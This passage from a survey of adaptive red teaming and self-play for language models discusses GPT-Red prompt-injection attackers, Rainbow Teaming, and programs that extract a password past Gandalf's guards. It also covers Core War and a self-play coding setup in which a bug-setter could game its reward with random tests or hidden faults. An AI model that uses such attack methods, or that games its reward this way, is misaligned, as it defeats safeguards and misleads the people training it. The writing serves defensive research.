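The cause of this narrowing is still uncertain. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out several possibilities. If the changing defender is responsible, attackers should narrow less against a fixed one. If some attacks succeed more often from the start, they should take over even against a fixed defender. Large training updates could also contribute, and part of the effect could come from measuring attacks of different lengths. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender narrowed more than the one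 in self-play, which is evidence against the first explanation, although they used a different algorithm.

Training against several defenders seems to help an attacker find more varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as web pages or emails to mislead AI agents that read it. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

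*DACE* (2026) directly rewards the attacker for variety, while the defender also trains on earlier attacks. The resulting defender resisted several automated attack methods not used in its training. As in AlphaStar's league, the purpose of the attackers' variety is to train one robust defender.

### Mapping attacks on a model that stays fixed

A tester may want the varied attacks themselves. Samvelyan's thesis, which also contains the football diagnosis, describes Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that searches for many different prompts that make a model misbehave. Like MAP-Elites, it stores them in an archive by type, for instance with the subject of the request on one axis and the style of the attack on the other. This keeps the search from settling on one tactic. Meta used the method to test the Llama 3 models and make them safer.

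Anne and colleagues point out that Rainbow Teaming and its successors, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and RainbowPlus, search for attacks against a fixed model, so the archive of attacks may go out of date once developers retrain the model. An archive of single prompts also cannot store an attack spread over several messages.

### Strategies written as computer code

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) combined the two approaches. A language model wrote game strategies as short programs, which then played each other. The first game was Car Tag, in which a pursuer chases an evader, much like Cat-and-mouse. The researchers compared four variants, each producing 250 strategies per side.

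| Variant | How it works | Best single strategy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Improves one strategy per side, using match results | Strong pursuer, highest-rated evader | Low |
| Novelty search | Keeps every new kind of strategy, good or bad | Strong pursuer, weak evader | High |
| Quality-diversity | Keeps new kinds, and better versions of old ones | Strong on both sides | High |
| Open loop | Rewrites one strategy without seeing results | Strong pursuer, weak evader | Low |

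The differences between the best strategies were not statistically significant, so the third column is only a rough guide. Dharna and colleagues also calculated a QD-score for each variant, which is the average win rate over a map of 625 cells, counting empty cells as 0. The quality-diversity variant had the highest average score.

The QD-score and the rating of the best strategy can rank methods differently. A method that fills 100 cells with strategies that win 80% of their games scores 80/625, or 0.128. One that fills 300 cells with strategies that win 40% scores 0.192, even if none of its strategies could beat the other method's best. In Car Tag, the vanilla variant found the highest-rated evader but explored relatively little. The map also overstates variety if programs with different code play the same way, because Dharna and colleagues placed strategies on it by the text of the program,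 not by how they played.

In a second game, Gandalf, programs tried to get a secret password out of a language model with seven levels of defence. All the variants except open loop broke the first six levels reliably enough to count as successes, but none broke the seventh, which combines the guards from levels three to six. The archive contained a way past each guard, but no single program that could get past them all. Attacks that got past the guards on incoming questions tended to fail against the guards on answers, and vice versa.

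The language model then wrote new defences. Within ten attempts, each variant had defences that stopped all 18 strong attackers in the test. Dharna and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play would close weaknesses soon after finding them. But the 18 attackers did not adapt to the new defences, and stopping a known attack was the easy part in Go as well.

### Programs that face every earlier winner

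In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used Core War to test a method much closer to fictitious play. In this 1984 game, programs share a simulated computer's memory, and each is written to crash the others. The researchers first had a language model evolve a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average. As with the cats and mice, none of the specialists was a good all-rounder, even though they did well as a set.

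Digital Red Queen instead evolves each new program against all the earlier winners. Within a round, it uses MAP-Elites to keep the search varied, and the programs did worse without this step. Over 96 runs, later winners beat or tied a growing share of human-written programs they had not trained against, and one of the best beat or tied about 85%. Training against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

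The programs became more general, and winners from different runs grew more alike in how well they did against each human opponent. Their source code stayed as varied as before, so counting different-looking programs would have hidden this convergence. The convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

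These results support training against past opponents, but they don't measure exploitability, because the people who wrote the human programs hadn't seen the evolved winners.

### When the task-setter stops teaching

Some language models train on problems they create themselves. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model inserted bugs into real software and then tried to repair them. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it did better than a model that learned from problems and tests prepared by people.

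Wei and colleagues nevertheless argue that this kind of self-play would stop working if the task-setter became too good at its own job. The solver earns 1 for a repair that passes every test and −1 otherwise. It usually makes eight attempts at each bug. If a share s of them succeeds, the task-setter earns

1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and some fail, or −0.8 if all succeed or all fail

The setter therefore does best with bugs that are hard but possible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, its average reward is almost exactly

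1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26, close to the 0.2 or so that Wei and colleagues read from their graph.

A setter could reach that success rate without teaching the solver anything. If it writes a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time whatever it does. The setter already gets its highest possible reward, so neither side can gain by changing, and they have reached a useless equilibrium. Banning random tests isn't enough, because the setter could hide a random fault in the software and scramble the code until the solver can't find it.

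A less powerful setter could stick to one kind of exercise. For example, if the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the setter can add digits whenever the solver improves, so the solver keeps failing at the same rate and never practises anything else.

In chess and Go, a player benefits only when the opponent does worse, so a player who finds a weakness is rewarded for using it. Wei and colleagues expect enough self-play in such games to lead to superhuman play. KataGo shows that self-play may still leave a serious weakness, even though players are rewarded for exposing it. The bug-setter, by contrast, is rewarded for producing a particular failure rate, whether or not the failures are instructive.

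The argument is theoretical, and the setter's training in the experiment could go wrong even if it never discovered these tricks. When it received only simple instructions, its bugs became trivial one-line changes. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code and undo past changes produced more useful exercises. Wei and colleagues recommend using varied real software, keeping the setter close to its original instructions, and limiting self-play so that it doesn't learn to exploit the reward.

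Safety training is closer to Go in this respect, since the attacker gains only when the defender loses. But an unreliable judge could still cause similar trouble. If it labels borderline requests inconsistently, an attacker could keep sending them, and the defender would keep losing points without learning anything useful.

### Testing with attackers the model has never met

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, its newest model in July 2026, come closer to answering the question than most. OpenAI trained the model on attacks from GPT-Red but held back the strongest half of a set of attacks, some whole datasets, and all attacks on coding agents. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the held-back attacks, depending on the group. It also scored 100% on a collection of attacks that people wrote in 2025, after a manual check corrected one grading error. When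 GPT-Red made new attacks in a similar setting, fewer than 4% succeeded.

These tests show that the model learned more than a list of known prompts. But the 2025 attackers could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red was the attacker that had supplied the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

A stronger test would be to freeze the finished model and train new attackers against it. These attackers should start from different language models, use different training methods, and have no access to the attacks used in the defender's training. They should be able to send several messages and change their approach after each answer. Skilled people should attack the same frozen model too, with enough time to return to ideas that nearly worked.

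Researchers would need to measure how each attacker's success rate changes with the amount of computing it uses. They should run the same attacks on a model that had the same amount of safety training on fixed attacks, to see whether self-play made the difference. People should check the apparent successes and a sample of the answers that the judge called safe. The tests should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would appear safe but be useless.

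The attackers need testing too. Researchers have a list of weaknesses to test them on in Connect Four, but not for a language model. They could instead plant a weakness by training a copy of the model to fail on an unusual kind of message, without telling the attackers which kind. If the attackers found the planted weakness but kept failing against the original model, even with as much computing as its safety training had used, that would be good evidence that the original resists attackers it has never faced. If they missed the planted weakness, their failure against the original would be very weak evidence.
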